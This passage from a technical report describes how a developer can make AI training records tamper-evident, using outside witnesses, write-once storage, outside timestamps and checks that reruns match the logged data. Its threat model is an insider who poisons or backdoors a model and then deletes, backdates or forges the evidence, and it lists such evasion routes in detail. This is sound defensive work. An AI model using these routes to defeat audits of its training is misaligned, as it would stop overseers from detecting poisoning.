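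| IPng Networks | kladje | Testing | Best effort, with support until December 2029 |
| IPng Networks | krabbel | Staging | Best effort, with support until December 2029 |
| Geomys | Navigli | Staging | To keep it running for the foreseeable future |

Including Mullvad's, there are at least six witnesses from four organisations. None of the five in the table is a production service. Google was still preparing a production witness in April 2026 and invites anyone who needs a guaranteed service level to contact it. IPng Networks is building one but has given no launch date, though it has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness "has decent odds of encountering bugs" and that failures don't alert anyone by phone.

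Production witnesses already exist for Sigsum's logs. Sigsum has released a ready-made policy, sigsum-generic-2025-1, that uses production logs and witnesses, and Glasklar Teknik, a company that works on Sigsum, runs its own witness. A developer would have to ask whether a witness operator would also accept a training log.

A developer building a log now shouldn't let training depend on the public witnesses alone. It could pay two or three outside organisations, such as its auditor or a university, to run the open-source witness software under contract, and add the public witnesses to the number that monitors require.

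### Whether Rekor has witnesses

Rekor never compares the checkpoints registered in it, so registering them there doesn't replace a witness. Whether Rekor's own log has witnesses is a separate question, which affects anyone who puts entries there directly.

When version 2 came out in October 2025, Sigstore promised that witnessing would follow "soon". Version 2.0.1 enabled it a month later, according to Sigstore's *Releases* page. The software can therefore collect witness signatures, but this doesn't show that the public log has them. Sigstore's 2026 post about the future of the two versions doesn't mention witnesses. According to Transparency.dev, an earlier group of witnesses called OmniWitness did monitor Sigstore's log.

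A developer can check whether outside witnesses sign the checkpoints of the log it plans to use by downloading a current one and looking for signatures other than the log's own. If there are any, the developer still has to configure the loader to require them.

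## Keeping the underlying records in write-once storage

Honest witnesses stop the administrator from rewriting entry 5 unnoticed, but they can't stop anyone from deleting environment B. Entry 5 holds only hashes, so after a deletion the investigator could prove that someone registered an environment at 10:20 on 3 March and that its files are gone, but couldn't work out what the environment taught the model or whether it was poisoned. Deletion is also safer for an insider than swapping in a clean copy, because it can pass for an accident.

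In *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) likewise object that tamper-evident logs of computer activity don't prevent an attacker from deleting the evidence. They cite a report that analysts found signs of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they investigated.

Write-once storage, often called WORM for "write once, read many", does not allow a record to be overwritten or deleted until a set date. For the example run, it should hold the list of what each training step used, as well as the files, manifests, provenance records and salts that authors save before registering their material.

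### Cloud object locks

Amazon's S3 service stores files in containers called buckets, and its Object Lock feature protects a particular version of a file until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes:

| | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who can delete the file or shorten the lock | Users with a special bypass permission | No user, including the account's root user |
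| How someone could still destroy the file early | Use the permission | Delete the whole AWS account |

Governance mode stops the employee but probably not the administrator, who may have the bypass permission or be able to grant it. S3's web console includes the bypass instruction by default, so a user with the permission can delete a protected file without any extra step. Compliance mode stops an administrator who can't close the account, but not the developer as a whole, which can.

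S3 also offers legal holds, which have no end date. Any user with the right permission can remove one, so a hold does not protect files from the administrator. It is still useful at the start of an investigation for keeping files whose locks are about to expire.

Some of the defaults can leave files unprotected. Enabling Object Lock on a bucket, the first of two steps that AWS describes, makes locking possible but doesn't lock any files. A default lock then covers only new files, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enabling S3 Object Lock on existing buckets* (2023), so the developer has to lock existing files separately.

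A lock set on an individual file also overrides the bucket's default. In a bucket with a ten-year default, the employee could upload environment B with a one-day lock. A bucket policy can impose a minimum period, but an administrator may be able to change the policy. The loader should therefore read each file's lock and refuse the file if the lock is in the wrong mode or ends too soon.

The employee can still upload a clean environment B under the same name, because the lock doesn't reserve the file's name. Anyone who requests the file by name will then get the clean version. The poisoned version is still there, and the investigator can find it by listing all versions and checking which one matches entry 5.

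The developer will find it hard to choose an end date at the time of a run, because nobody knows when a backdoor might be discovered. With S3's variable retention, the developer could place a hold on environment B for as long as any model trained on it is in use, and set a duration of five years. When someone releases the hold, S3 sets the end date to five years from that moment. Releasing the hold too early therefore still leaves five years of protection, and reducing the duration can't make the current end date earlier.

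### Tape, discs and write-once drives

Tape drives will not overwrite a write-once cartridge, and a recordable disc changes permanently when a laser writes to it. A remote attacker can't reach a cartridge or disc stored in a safe, and closing a cloud account doesn't affect it. But anyone who can open the safe can destroy it, so a second set should be kept in another building under someone else's control.

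Ahmad and colleagues describe two drawbacks of commercial write-once drives. Someone has to replace a full drive by hand, and an administrator who reads a drive remotely, through a computer that may be compromised, has no proof that the data came from the drive. The second drawback matters less for training files, because the investigator can check the data against the hash in the log.

The drives are also slow. Saving 1 megabyte took 128 milliseconds on a write-once USB drive and 24 on a write-once memory card, compared with 6 milliseconds on Ahmad and colleagues' device.

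### A separate logging device

The machine that runs the training job keeps its own log of which programs ran and which files they opened, and an insider who takes over the machine can erase that log. Sending each record to safe storage before allowing the action it describes would slow the machine too much. Audit systems therefore collect records in memory and send them in batches, sometimes tens of seconds apart. An attacker can delete the records still in memory in a few hundred milliseconds.

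HardLog, the system built by Ahmad and colleagues, sends the records over USB to a small separate computer that only adds data and never overwrites it. The system treats 11 types of event as critical, including starting a program and changing permissions. Before a critical event can go ahead, the machine must send the device all the records in memory. For 33 more frequent types, such as reading a file, the event goes ahead and the record follows within a fixed maximum delay:

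d = 2t + c

Here t is the time to send a full memory buffer, and c is the time to free up the processor and the connection. The factor of 2 covers a record that arrives just after a transfer has started and has to wait for the next one. With a 1-megabyte buffer, t was about 6 milliseconds. In 1,000 runs of a stress test that produced records as fast as possible, the longest delay was under 15 milliseconds. With a 10-megabyte buffer, it was 83 milliseconds.

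HardLog slowed eight common programs by 6.3% on average, compared with 9.5% for Linux's standard audit system, which doesn't protect its records. The largest slowdown was 48%, for the database Redis. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test a training job, and one that reads many small files might also slow down considerably. For the strongest protection, a developer would treat loading a training file as a critical event, so that the record reaches the device before the job gets the file.

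But HardLog doesn't protect against its administrator, who can delete records from the device remotely, or against someone with physical access. For a training log, the deletion key should belong to someone who doesn't run the training machines, ideally an outsider, and the device should be in a locked room.

Once the device is full, it accepts no new records, and the machine pauses any program whose actions must be recorded. An insider could halt training by filling the device but couldn't erase earlier records. Ahmad and colleagues give a gigabyte a day as a typical upper limit for one machine, and at that rate a 64-gigabyte device fills in about two months.

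Ahmad and colleagues' prototype cost $120. Its code repository has been read-only since August 2025, so a developer using it would have to maintain the software. *The Reverse File System* (2025) describes a newer device, Socarrat, that costs about €100 with a Raspberry Pi computer and appears to Windows, Linux or macOS as an ordinary USB disk.

### The rule for US broker-dealers

US financial regulation offers a legal model that has been used for decades. From 1997, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep electronic records only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the original wording partly assumed optical discs. The SEC accepted combinations of hardware and software in 2003, and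 software alone in 2019.

The 2022 amendment lets a firm keep an audit trail instead. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The firm must also be able to recreate the original record. Firms had complained that their write-once systems were expensive and existed only to satisfy the rule, while their staff worked from other systems. Regulators, too, usually asked for records from those working systems. But the SEC noted that its staff would request the write-once copy if they suspected that someone had altered a record.

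The main reason to keep a copy of training records is to have something to check when someone suspects alteration. The SEC designed the audit trail to protect records as well as write-once storage does, but an administrator with full control of an audit-trail system might be able to erase a record together with its history. Broker-dealers also face inspections and penalties that an AI developer may not. An audit trail is enough for drafts, but a developer should use write-once storage for every version that a training job may load. Having the loader read from that storage also avoids the broker-dealers' problem of maintaining a separate collection that nobody uses.

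Other parts of the rule are worth copying. The current text in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a backup system or other redundancy, and automatic checks that the system stores records completely and accurately. Firms that use write-once storage must also be able to account for who entered the records.

Someone must promise in writing to give regulators the records if the firm fails to do so. Before 2022 this had to be a third party, but the firm can now name one of its own executives. An AI developer should choose a third party, because an executive may be the one hiding data poisoning.

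### What each option assumes

| Storage | What the developer has to rely on |
|---|---|
| Governance mode | Everyone with the bypass permission is honest |
| Compliance mode | Nobody who can close the account wants the records gone |
| Tape or discs | Whoever controls the safe is honest |
| HardLog | The device's administrator is honest, and nobody tampers with the hardware |
| Audit trail | Nobody can erase both a record and its history |
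| Compliance mode in an outsider's account | The outsider is honest and keeps the account open |

Only the last option protects against the developer as a whole, although tape in an outsider's safe would work too. The developer can encrypt the files first so that the outsider can't read them, but then somebody outside the company needs a copy of the key, because the developer could otherwise make the records unreadable by destroying its own copy.

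### How write-once storage fails

| Failure | Result | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The lock is too short | An insider can delete the file before anyone investigates | List every file's end date and compare it with the required one |
| Someone moves the clock forward | A device that relies on its own clock releases files early | Compare its clock with an outside source, and look for jumps |
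| Someone closes the account | Every file in it disappears | Fetch a file every day from a machine outside the account |
| Someone loses the encryption key | The file is intact but nobody can read it | Decrypt sample files regularly |
| A damaged file gets locked in | The lock preserves the damage | Recompute the hash from the saved copy before signing the entry |
| Someone alters a record before it is locked | The lock preserves the false version, and its hash matches | Compare the record with independent evidence |

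The last failure is the hardest to detect, because every check on the storage passes. With an environment, the investigator at least has the files the model trained on, because the loader accepts no others. A provenance record has no such check, so if the employee names the wrong author and the reviewer misses it, the storage will preserve the false statement for years.

### When the developer has to delete something

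A compliance-mode lock prevents the developer from deleting training data until the lock expires, even if the developer has to erase some of it sooner. The dataset may contain personal data, for example, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people in some circumstances require a company to delete data about them. It may also contain material that is illegal to possess.

The usual solution is to encrypt each file with its own key before locking it, and to keep the keys in storage that allows deletion. When the developer destroys a key and all its copies, the locked file becomes unreadable, but its hash stays in the log. With 32-byte keys, a dataset of a billion documents would need only 32 gigabytes to store the keys.

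Suppose one test file in environment B contains a person's medical details. If that file has its own key, the developer can make the file unreadable and leave the rest of the environment available. The manifest still lists its hash, so the investigator can tell which file is missing.

This method gives insiders a new way to destroy evidence. An administrator who can delete keys can make all of environment B unreadable and claim it was for a privacy request. Destroying a key should therefore require approval from two people outside the team that made the file, and a log entry giving the reason. An outside party should hold a backup of the keys and destroy its copy only after checking that entry. The backup also protects against accidental loss of the keys.

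Destroying the key has other limits:

- It doesn't affect unencrypted copies, such as the loader's private copy on the training cluster. The developer has to find and delete those separately.
- Anyone who kept a copy of the key, or who breaks the encryption in future, can read the file again.
- If the salt survives, someone can still test guesses about short or predictable content against the hash. If the developer destroys the salt as well, nobody can confirm that a copy found later is the original.
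- A regulator or court may not accept an unreadable copy as a deleted one, particularly for material that is illegal to possess. The developer needs legal advice on this before choosing a long lock.

Scanning for personal and illegal material before locking the files will avoid some of these cases.

### Configuration checklist

For S3, the developer should confirm the following before the first run:

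- The bucket has Object Lock enabled, which nobody can later undo, according to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*.
- The default is compliance mode, with a period that covers the model's expected use and several years afterwards.
- A bucket policy sets a minimum period, and the loader checks the actual lock on every file.
- Files that were in the bucket before the default have their own locks.
- The people who can close the account don't administer the log, and closing it requires two of them.
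- A second copy exists in an account that an outside party owns.
- Each file that might need deletion has its own key, and an outside party holds a backup of the keys.

### The deletion drill

The developer should test the lock by trying to delete a small decoy environment, at least every few months and after any change to permissions. The test should not use a real environment, which would be lost if the lock failed. The decoy needs the same lock settings as a real environment and its own log entry, marked as a test.

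1. An administrator with the broadest permissions requests permanent deletion of the decoy, giving its version number. S3 should refuse with a 403 error.
2. The administrator tries to shorten the lock and to switch it to governance mode. Both attempts should fail.
3. The administrator deletes the decoy by name only. S3 should reply "200 OK" and hide the file behind a delete marker, which looks like a successful deletion, but the locked version should still be there.
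4. The administrator uploads a different file under the same name.
5. Someone from another team finds the original version, decrypts it with the backup key, and checks it against the log entry using the saved salt.
6. The same person repeats the check with the outside party's copy, using no credentials from the main account. This shows whether the records would survive the account's closure.

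## Fixing dates with outside timestamps

Write-once storage preserves a record as it was when someone locked it, but the date in the record may be false. Suppose investigators ask in September whether anyone inspected environment B before the run. An administrator can set a server's clock back to 3 March, write an inspection report and sign it with a key that was in use then. The report will be dated 3 March and its signature will be valid. An insider can backdate records this way whenever they control both the clock and the key.

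If outsiders hold the log's March checkpoints, the administrator can't insert the report among the March entries. But reports and emails are often never logged, and an entry added in September can still carry a March timestamp.

An outside timestamp ties a hash to a time that the insider doesn't control. It proves that the data existed by that time, but not that the data was new, true or the only version.

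### The earliest and latest possible dates

To show that a record existed before a certain moment, its author has to use it to cause an event that others can observe, such as the printing of its hash. To show that the record was created after a certain moment, the author has to include something in it that nobody could have predicted before then. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) set out both principles in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*.

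The hash of the newest Bitcoin block is a suitable unpredictable value. If the inspection report contains the hash of a block from the morning of 3 March, nobody can have finished the report before that block existed. An outside timestamp at 10:30 then shows that the report was finished by that time. The block hash alone would not prevent backdating, because old block hashes stay public and the administrator could copy one in September.

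The earliest date applies only to the finished report, since a script can paste a fresh value into year-old text. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, therefore advise treating a timestamp, in general, only as evidence against backdating. They make an exception for work that can't proceed without the value, such as a telephone switch that needs data from the previous call to connect the next one. A training job could take its random seed from a value published just before 11:05. The order of the training examples would then depend on that value, so nobody could have listed in advance which examples each step used. Entry 3 would register the rule for choosing the seed.

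### Linked timestamps and the newspaper

Haber and Stornetta wanted a digital equivalent of a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages. In their main scheme, a client sends the hash of a document to a timestamping service, which returns a signed certificate:

C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n, L_n)

L_n = (t_{n−1}, id_{n−1}, y_{n−1}, H(L_{n−1}))

Here n is the number of the request, t_n the time, id_n the client and y_n the hash. L_n links the certificate to the one before it. After the next request, the service also sends this client the next client's ID. Anyone who doubts the certificate can ask the next client for their certificate, which should contain y_n, and can continue along the chain.

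The service can't backdate a report to 3 March, because it would have to put the report's hash into the certificates that followed, and other clients already hold those. It can't give a certificate next week's date either, because it would need hashes that clients haven't sent yet. The remaining attack is to invent a whole chain of certificates, long enough that even the most suspicious challenger would give up before checking all of it.

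Publishing a hash from the real chain prevents this. Bayer and colleagues proposed combining many timestamp requests in a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper, which libraries would keep on microfilm. Surety, the company Haber and Stornetta founded, began timestamping in 1995, according to NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*. Surety's *Our Technology* describes a weekly summary hash in *The New York Times*. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* points out that a customer can check a timestamp against the printed hash without trusting Surety. But the printed hash alone dates a record only to within a week.

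### Timestamp authorities

A timestamp authority is a service that signs a hash together with the current time. The usual standard is RFC 3161, by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. To stamp a checkpoint:

1. The log sends the authority the checkpoint's hash, the name of the hash function and a nonce, which is a random number for this request only. It should also ask for the authority's certificate, which a verifier may need years later.
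2. The authority checks the hash's length, adds the time and a serial number, and signs the result with a key that it uses only for timestamps. The signed result is a token.
3. The log checks that the token has the right hash, hash function and nonce. It also checks the signature, whether the authority's certificate is still valid, and whether the authority's stated policy is acceptable.

A token can state the accuracy of its time. If the time is 10:30:02 and the accuracy is one second, the authority created the token between 10:30:01 and 10:30:03. In *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)*, Pinkas, Pope and Ross (2003) set a baseline accuracy of one second or better. If two tokens' ranges overlap, their times don't show which came first unless the authority guarantees the order.

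The verifier has to trust the authority's clock and honesty. RFC 3161 allows a company to run its own authority, but that authority gives no protection if the administrator controls it.

If a timestamping authority retires its key for an ordinary reason and states that reason, earlier tokens stay valid. If it revokes the key's certificate without giving a reason, verifiers have to reject every token signed with that key. If the key is stolen, nobody can trust its tokens without other evidence, because the thief can backdate new ones. Adams and colleagues suggest two sources of such evidence, an audit trail of all the authority's tokens or a second token from another authority.

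### Anchoring in Bitcoin

A public blockchain can replace the newspaper. Bitcoin stores transactions in blocks, each containing the hash of the previous block, and computers around the world keep copies. A block's header includes a time and the root of a Merkle tree of its transactions. Anyone who puts a hash into a transaction can prove that the hashed data existed when the block was made. Chen and colleagues put the root of their training records on a blockchain for this reason.

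OpenTimestamps, a project by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, makes this free by combining many users' hashes into one transaction. Its servers build a Merkle tree from the hashes they receive each second. A "calendar" server stores the root and is supposed to record it in Bitcoin later. The user receives a provisional proof in about a second and can download the complete one after a few hours. Until then, the proof depends on the calendar staying online. By default, the software uses two calendars and needs only one of them to stay online.

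Todd expects a block's time to be accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly within a day, even if a sizable minority of the people producing blocks try to falsify it. That isn't precise enough to show that entry 5 came 45 minutes before the training job started.

Todd (2017), in *Disposable Key Trusted Timestamping Design*, suggests combining the two methods by having an authority issue a token with the precise time and then recording that token in Bitcoin. If someone later steals the authority's key, tokens recorded there before the theft remain credible. Todd also sketches an authority that uses a different key for each short period and deletes it afterwards, so that a later thief can't sign for that period.

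### Dated witness signatures

The dated signatures of outside witnesses also serve as timestamps. If at least one signer is honest and has an accurate clock, the checkpoint existed by the latest time among the signatures. A witness may sign the same checkpoint again later, so someone should keep the first set of signatures.

Haber and Stornetta's other scheme is similar, but the document's hash determines which k clients have to sign. If a fraction ε of clients are dishonest, a forger needs an average of 1/ε^k attempts to find a hash that selects only dishonest ones. With 90% of clients dishonest and 500 signers, that is about 8 × 10^22 attempts. The witnesses of a training log are known in advance, so the log's protection depends on how many are honest and how many signatures the verifier requires.

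| Method | Precision | Delay | Cost | Whom to trust | Expired or stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked timestamps with a newspaper | A week from the printed hash alone | Up to a week | Commercial service | Nobody, once the hash is in print | Does not affect the printed hash |
| Timestamp authority | About a second | About a second | Free or paid | The authority | Renew before expiry; theft discredits all its tokens |
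| OpenTimestamps | Two or three hours | A few hours | Free | The Bitcoin network | No signing key behind the date |
| Witness signatures | Depends on the witnesses' clocks | Usually under a second | Nothing extra | At least one of the signers | Theft of one key leaves the other signatures |

Most developers should use witness signatures, and a timestamping authority for precise times. They should also record the authority's timestamp tokens in the Bitcoin blockchain once a day, in case someone steals a key.

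### Renewing old timestamps

If the hash function behind a timestamp is becoming unsafe, the developer can preserve the old date by getting a new timestamp before the function breaks. The new timestamp has to cover both the document and the old certificate, because once someone can find two documents with the same old hash, the old certificate matches both. Bayer and colleagues made this correction to Haber and Stornetta's original suggestion of stamping only the certificate. For the example run, the developer would stamp new hashes of the stored files together with the old tokens, proofs and entries, since stamping the old root again would not be enough.

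### What changed in Rekor version 2

A Sigstore verifier must check whether someone signed a file before the short-lived signing certificate expired. Rekor version 1 supplies the time from its own clock. Sigstore's *Timestamps* points out that outsiders can't check that clock, and that the time isn't part of the data in the Merkle tree, so the operator can change it without changing the root.

Suppose the developer runs a private copy of version 1, and an insider kept a reviewer's temporary key from 3 March. In September, the insider could sign a new file with that key, and the administrator could set the file's time to 10:20 on 3 March. The certificate would appear to have been valid when the insider signed the file.

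Rekor version 2 no longer returns a signed time. Instead, the signer's software gets a token from a separate RFC 3161 authority. Sigstore didn't give a reason in its announcement, but these weaknesses probably explain the change. With a separate authority, Rekor's operator can't falsify the time alone.

A verifier now has to do the following:

- Get the authority's certificates from a trusted source and check the token's signature.
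- Check that the token covers the signature on the file. A token for the file alone would allow someone to sign it later.
- Check that the token's time falls within the signing certificate's validity period.
- Reject any version 2 entry without a token.

NVIDIA's AICR software won't sign with version 2 unless a timestamp authority is available. The public service still uses version 1 by default, so a training loader may encounter entries from both versions and should require an outside timestamp token for each entry. Sigstore lists several public authorities, including DigiCert, FreeTSA and its own, and provides software for running one. A developer who uses that software shouldn't let the log's administrator operate the authority.

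### Hourly timestamps for the example run

Suppose the log gets a token for its latest checkpoint at half past every hour, and each new entry includes the hash of the most recent token. The evidence limits when someone could have written entry 5:

| Evidence | Earliest time | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| The entry's claimed time, 10:20 | No limit | No limit |
| Token for the 10:30 checkpoint | No limit | 10:30 |
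| The same token, plus the 09:30 token's hash in the entry | 09:30 | 10:30 |
| Tokens at midnight instead, used the same way | Midnight at the start of 3 March | Midnight at the end of 3 March |

With hourly tokens, the true time can be at most 50 minutes before the claimed time or 10 minutes after it. The earliest possible time depends on the token's hash inside the entry. The 09:30 checkpoint covered only three entries, but this doesn't prove that entry 5 came later, because the administrator could have sent an old checkpoint for stamping.

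The hourly tokens prove that entry 5 existed before training started at 11:05. They don't prove this for the approval, which arrived at 11:00 and has no token until 11:30, so the developer should get an extra token before the job starts. With only daily tokens, someone could have written both entries that evening. A missing scheduled token widens the range of times when new entries could have been written, so an auditor should ask why it is missing.

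One token covers all six entries in the 10:30 checkpoint, because changing any of them would change the root, R6. An investigator dates entry 5 by checking its inclusion proof against the stamped checkpoint. The log needs 24 tokens a day, however many entries it has. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes how Todd used Merkle trees to timestamp 750 million files.

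### Stamping several versions

Haber and Stornetta argue that routine timestamping protects business records because a company usually learns which ones are incriminating only after stamping them. But a person who plants poison knows from the start which record will matter. On 3 March, the employee could write two provenance records for environment B, one naming the true author and one naming a colleague, and have both stamped. In September, the employee could reveal only the false record. Its March timestamp would be genuine but would not prove that it was the only record from March. Todd gives a similar example, in which someone stamps two conflicting chat logs and later reveals the more useful one.

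With a Merkle tree, the employee needs only one token for this trick. They could put 1,000 versions under one root, timestamp the root and later reveal one version with a proof of ten hashes. The proof wouldn't show what the other 999 contained. The investigator can't rely on the authority for a list of the employee's requests either, because RFC 3161 tokens don't identify the requester and the authority receives only hashes.

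An administrator can do the same with the whole log by getting 10:30 tokens for both R6 and R6′, the roots of the poisoned and clean trees. The investigator should therefore accept a stamped checkpoint only if enough outside witnesses signed it, and a record only if its hash is in that log. A second version of the record would then need its own entry, which anyone reading the log could find.

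## Checking that the log matches the training that took place

Suppose entry 5 had registered a clean copy of environment B, but the training job had loaded the poisoned one. Every check described so far would pass, and an investigator who inspected the stored environment in September would find nothing wrong.

The employee can't easily do this alone, because the loader refuses files whose hashes aren't in the log. But an administrator who can replace the loader can, and so can the developer as a whole. Either could then write in entry 7 that every step used the clean files.

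To expose a false log, an investigator can repeat part of the run, get a signed report from the processor about the software it ran, or ask for a mathematical proof that the weights came from the logged data. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on models much smaller than commercial ones.

### Repeating part of the run

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, uses copies of the weights saved during a run as evidence. The trainer keeps these copies and the data used between one copy and the next, in order. A verifier loads one copy, repeats the training steps on the recorded data and compares the result with the next copy. If the run used different data from what was recorded, the two should differ.

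Rerunning even an honest training run rarely gives exactly the same result. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors add in different orders, and the differences grow over many steps. The verifier therefore accepts any result within a tolerance, δ, which has to suit the hardware, the model and the dataset. *Proof-of-Learning* suggests, as one option, setting δ to the average size of a few training updates. Poisoning that moves the weights by less than δ can go unnoticed.

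To save time, the verifier repeats only the segments in which the weights changed most, because their results are the hardest to fake for a trainer who skipped the work. A poisoned segment may not be among them, so a verifier checking for poisoning should also pick segments at random.

Later researchers found that a trainer can forge records that pass these checks with less computation than honest training takes. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a full fix may require a better understanding of the mathematics of training. Jia and colleagues wanted to stop people from claiming models they hadn't paid to train, but a training log must also resist forgeries that take a lot of computation. An insider hiding poisoned data doesn't need to save computing time, and the developer as a whole can use its entire cluster.

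### Tying the data order to the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, aimed to catch a trainer with any realistic amount of computing power. In their method, the trainer has to compute the run's random seed from the dataset:

seed = H(H(d_1) ‖ H(d_2) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ x)

Here d_1 to d_a are the training examples, and x is a number the trainer picks so that it can run more than one experiment on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example gives an unrelated order. An insider therefore can't finish training and then search for a harmless dataset that would explain the same weights.

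The verifier also needs a cheap way to tell whether the job followed that order. Choi and colleagues found that a model does unusually well on examples it has just trained on, and that the effect fades as training continues. They measure it as:

M = L_v − L_d

L_d is the model's loss on one training example, which measures how badly the model predicts it, and L_v is the average loss on examples kept out of training. If the log lists certain examples as used just before the job saved a copy of the weights, M should be high for those examples in that copy. Testing 1% of the examples this way and checking the seed together take about 1.3% of the computation of the original run, and repeating suspicious segments adds to that.

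Most of their experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. In one, they secretly added code, equal to 5% of the declared data, to one segment of a run on web text. The memorisation test did not detect the code, because a verifier who doesn't know about the extra examples can't test for them. But the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, and repeating the training for that segment confirmed that the record was false.

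That 5% addition was large, about 25 million tokens in a segment of about 490 million. The 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant their backdoor would make up less than 0.1% of such a segment. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't address small additions and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It is better at exposing a developer that lies about a large part of its data.

### Removing the tolerance

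A verifier could catch much smaller changes if repeating the training honestly gave exactly the same weights. Abdullah X achieved this on a single processor, and Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) did so across three types of NVIDIA processor in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*.

In their method, the trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between processors. The exception is a value almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, which one processor may round up and another down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice when the auditor's own value is also near the halfway point.

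The two sides can then check that their weights match exactly by comparing hashes. Each puts its hashes in a Merkle tree, and if the roots differ, they work down the tree to the first saved copy of the weights that doesn't match. The auditor can show a judge where the trainer's record went wrong, and the judge only has to repeat that part of the training.

The method worked for training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and for fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. In the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per training step, although the auditor used only a tiny fraction of the entries. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training, which large models require, to future work.

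A dishonest trainer could influence the result by choosing how some numbers are rounded. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would only let the trainer select among models that the agreed data and settings could have produced, so it couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice. They have not fully worked out what such a trainer could achieve.

### Random checks on committed segments

If the verifier can't afford to repeat the whole run, the trainer must not know in advance which segments the verifier will choose. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, propose the following procedure:

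1. The trainer registers the dataset, model design and settings before the run.
2. During training, it divides the run into segments. For each one, it saves the starting weights, the state of the training algorithm, the list of examples used and the final weights.
3. After each pass through the data, it combines the hashes of these records in a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
4. The verifier draws segments using a random value that didn't exist before the root, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.
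5. The verifier repeats each chosen segment and divides the distance between the two final sets of weights by the distance that the weights moved in the repetition. If the result reaches the tolerance for any segment, the run fails.

The chance of success depends on how many segments the insider altered. Suppose a run has N segments, of which b are altered, and the verifier makes s random checks. One check misses the altered segments with probability 1 − b/N. All s checks miss them with probability (1 − b/N)^s, so the chance of catching at least one is:

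P = 1 − (1 − b/N)^s

For example, if the administrator used the poisoned environment in 10 of 1,000 segments and the verifier checks 50, the chance is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. For a run of 1,000 segments, the formula gives:

| Altered segments | 10 checks | 50 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 26% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 39% | 95% |
| 100 | 65% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

The formula allows the verifier to draw the same segment twice. Without repeats, the chance of detection is slightly higher, and 300 checks would find a single altered segment exactly 30% of the time. But 300 checks would mean rerunning 30% of the training.

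If an insider spreads poisoned data across all the segments, every segment the verifier checks will be altered, but each change may be small enough to fall within the tolerance. Putting the poisoned data in one segment makes the change larger, but the verifier can then detect it only by checking that segment.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the procedure on three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, using 10 checks per run. Corrupting 10% or more of the training examples altered the whole run, and the procedure rejected every such run. It also rejected every run in which they had reversed the sign of some of the training updates. When they invented 10% of a run, the procedure accepted it 31% to 47% of the time, roughly in line with the 35% the formula predicts. It accepted 2% to 4% of the runs that were 30% invented, and none of those that were half invented. It wrongly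 rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. If an insider altered just one segment, 10 checks would find it 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on the length of the run.

The system also compares statistics from the training updates with those from the verifier's own reference run. This comparison couldn't distinguish invented runs from honest ones, because the forger had copied the statistics from genuine training. Detection relied mostly on the spot-checks, which took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. Full verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as one training run, mainly because of the reference run.

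Nguyen and colleagues point out several weaknesses that a developer would have to fix:

- Image networks gave such variable results that the tolerance rose as high as 0.84, which means that a repetition could miss the recorded weights by 84% of the distance moved and still pass. One partly invented segment did pass.
- If the verifier announces a fixed number of checks one pass at a time, the trainer knows when the last check is over and can cheat from then on.
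- The design doesn't require each segment to start where the previous one ended, so a trainer could submit records from one run and a model from another.

For the example run, the verifier could wait until outside witnesses have signed a log checkpoint that covers entry 7, and then use the next Bitcoin block to choose the segments. The final weights of each segment should have the same hash as the starting weights of the next, from entry 0 to the released model. The developer would have to keep every saved copy of the weights until the verifier chooses. 1,000 copies of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, like the one in Abdullah X's test, would take up about 11 terabytes.

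### What reinforcement learning adds

Choi and colleagues say that their method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the trainer can't compute a seed from attempts that the model hasn't made yet. Repeating segments can still work if the job has recorded each attempt, but the verifier then has more to check:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Did this version of the model produce the attempt? | Run the saved weights on the recorded tokens and see whether the model was likely to choose them |
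| Did the logged environment give these responses? | Repeat the recorded commands in the stored environment |
| Did the logged grader give this score? | Run the stored grader on the attempt |
| Did these attempts and scores produce the next weights? | Repeat the training update |

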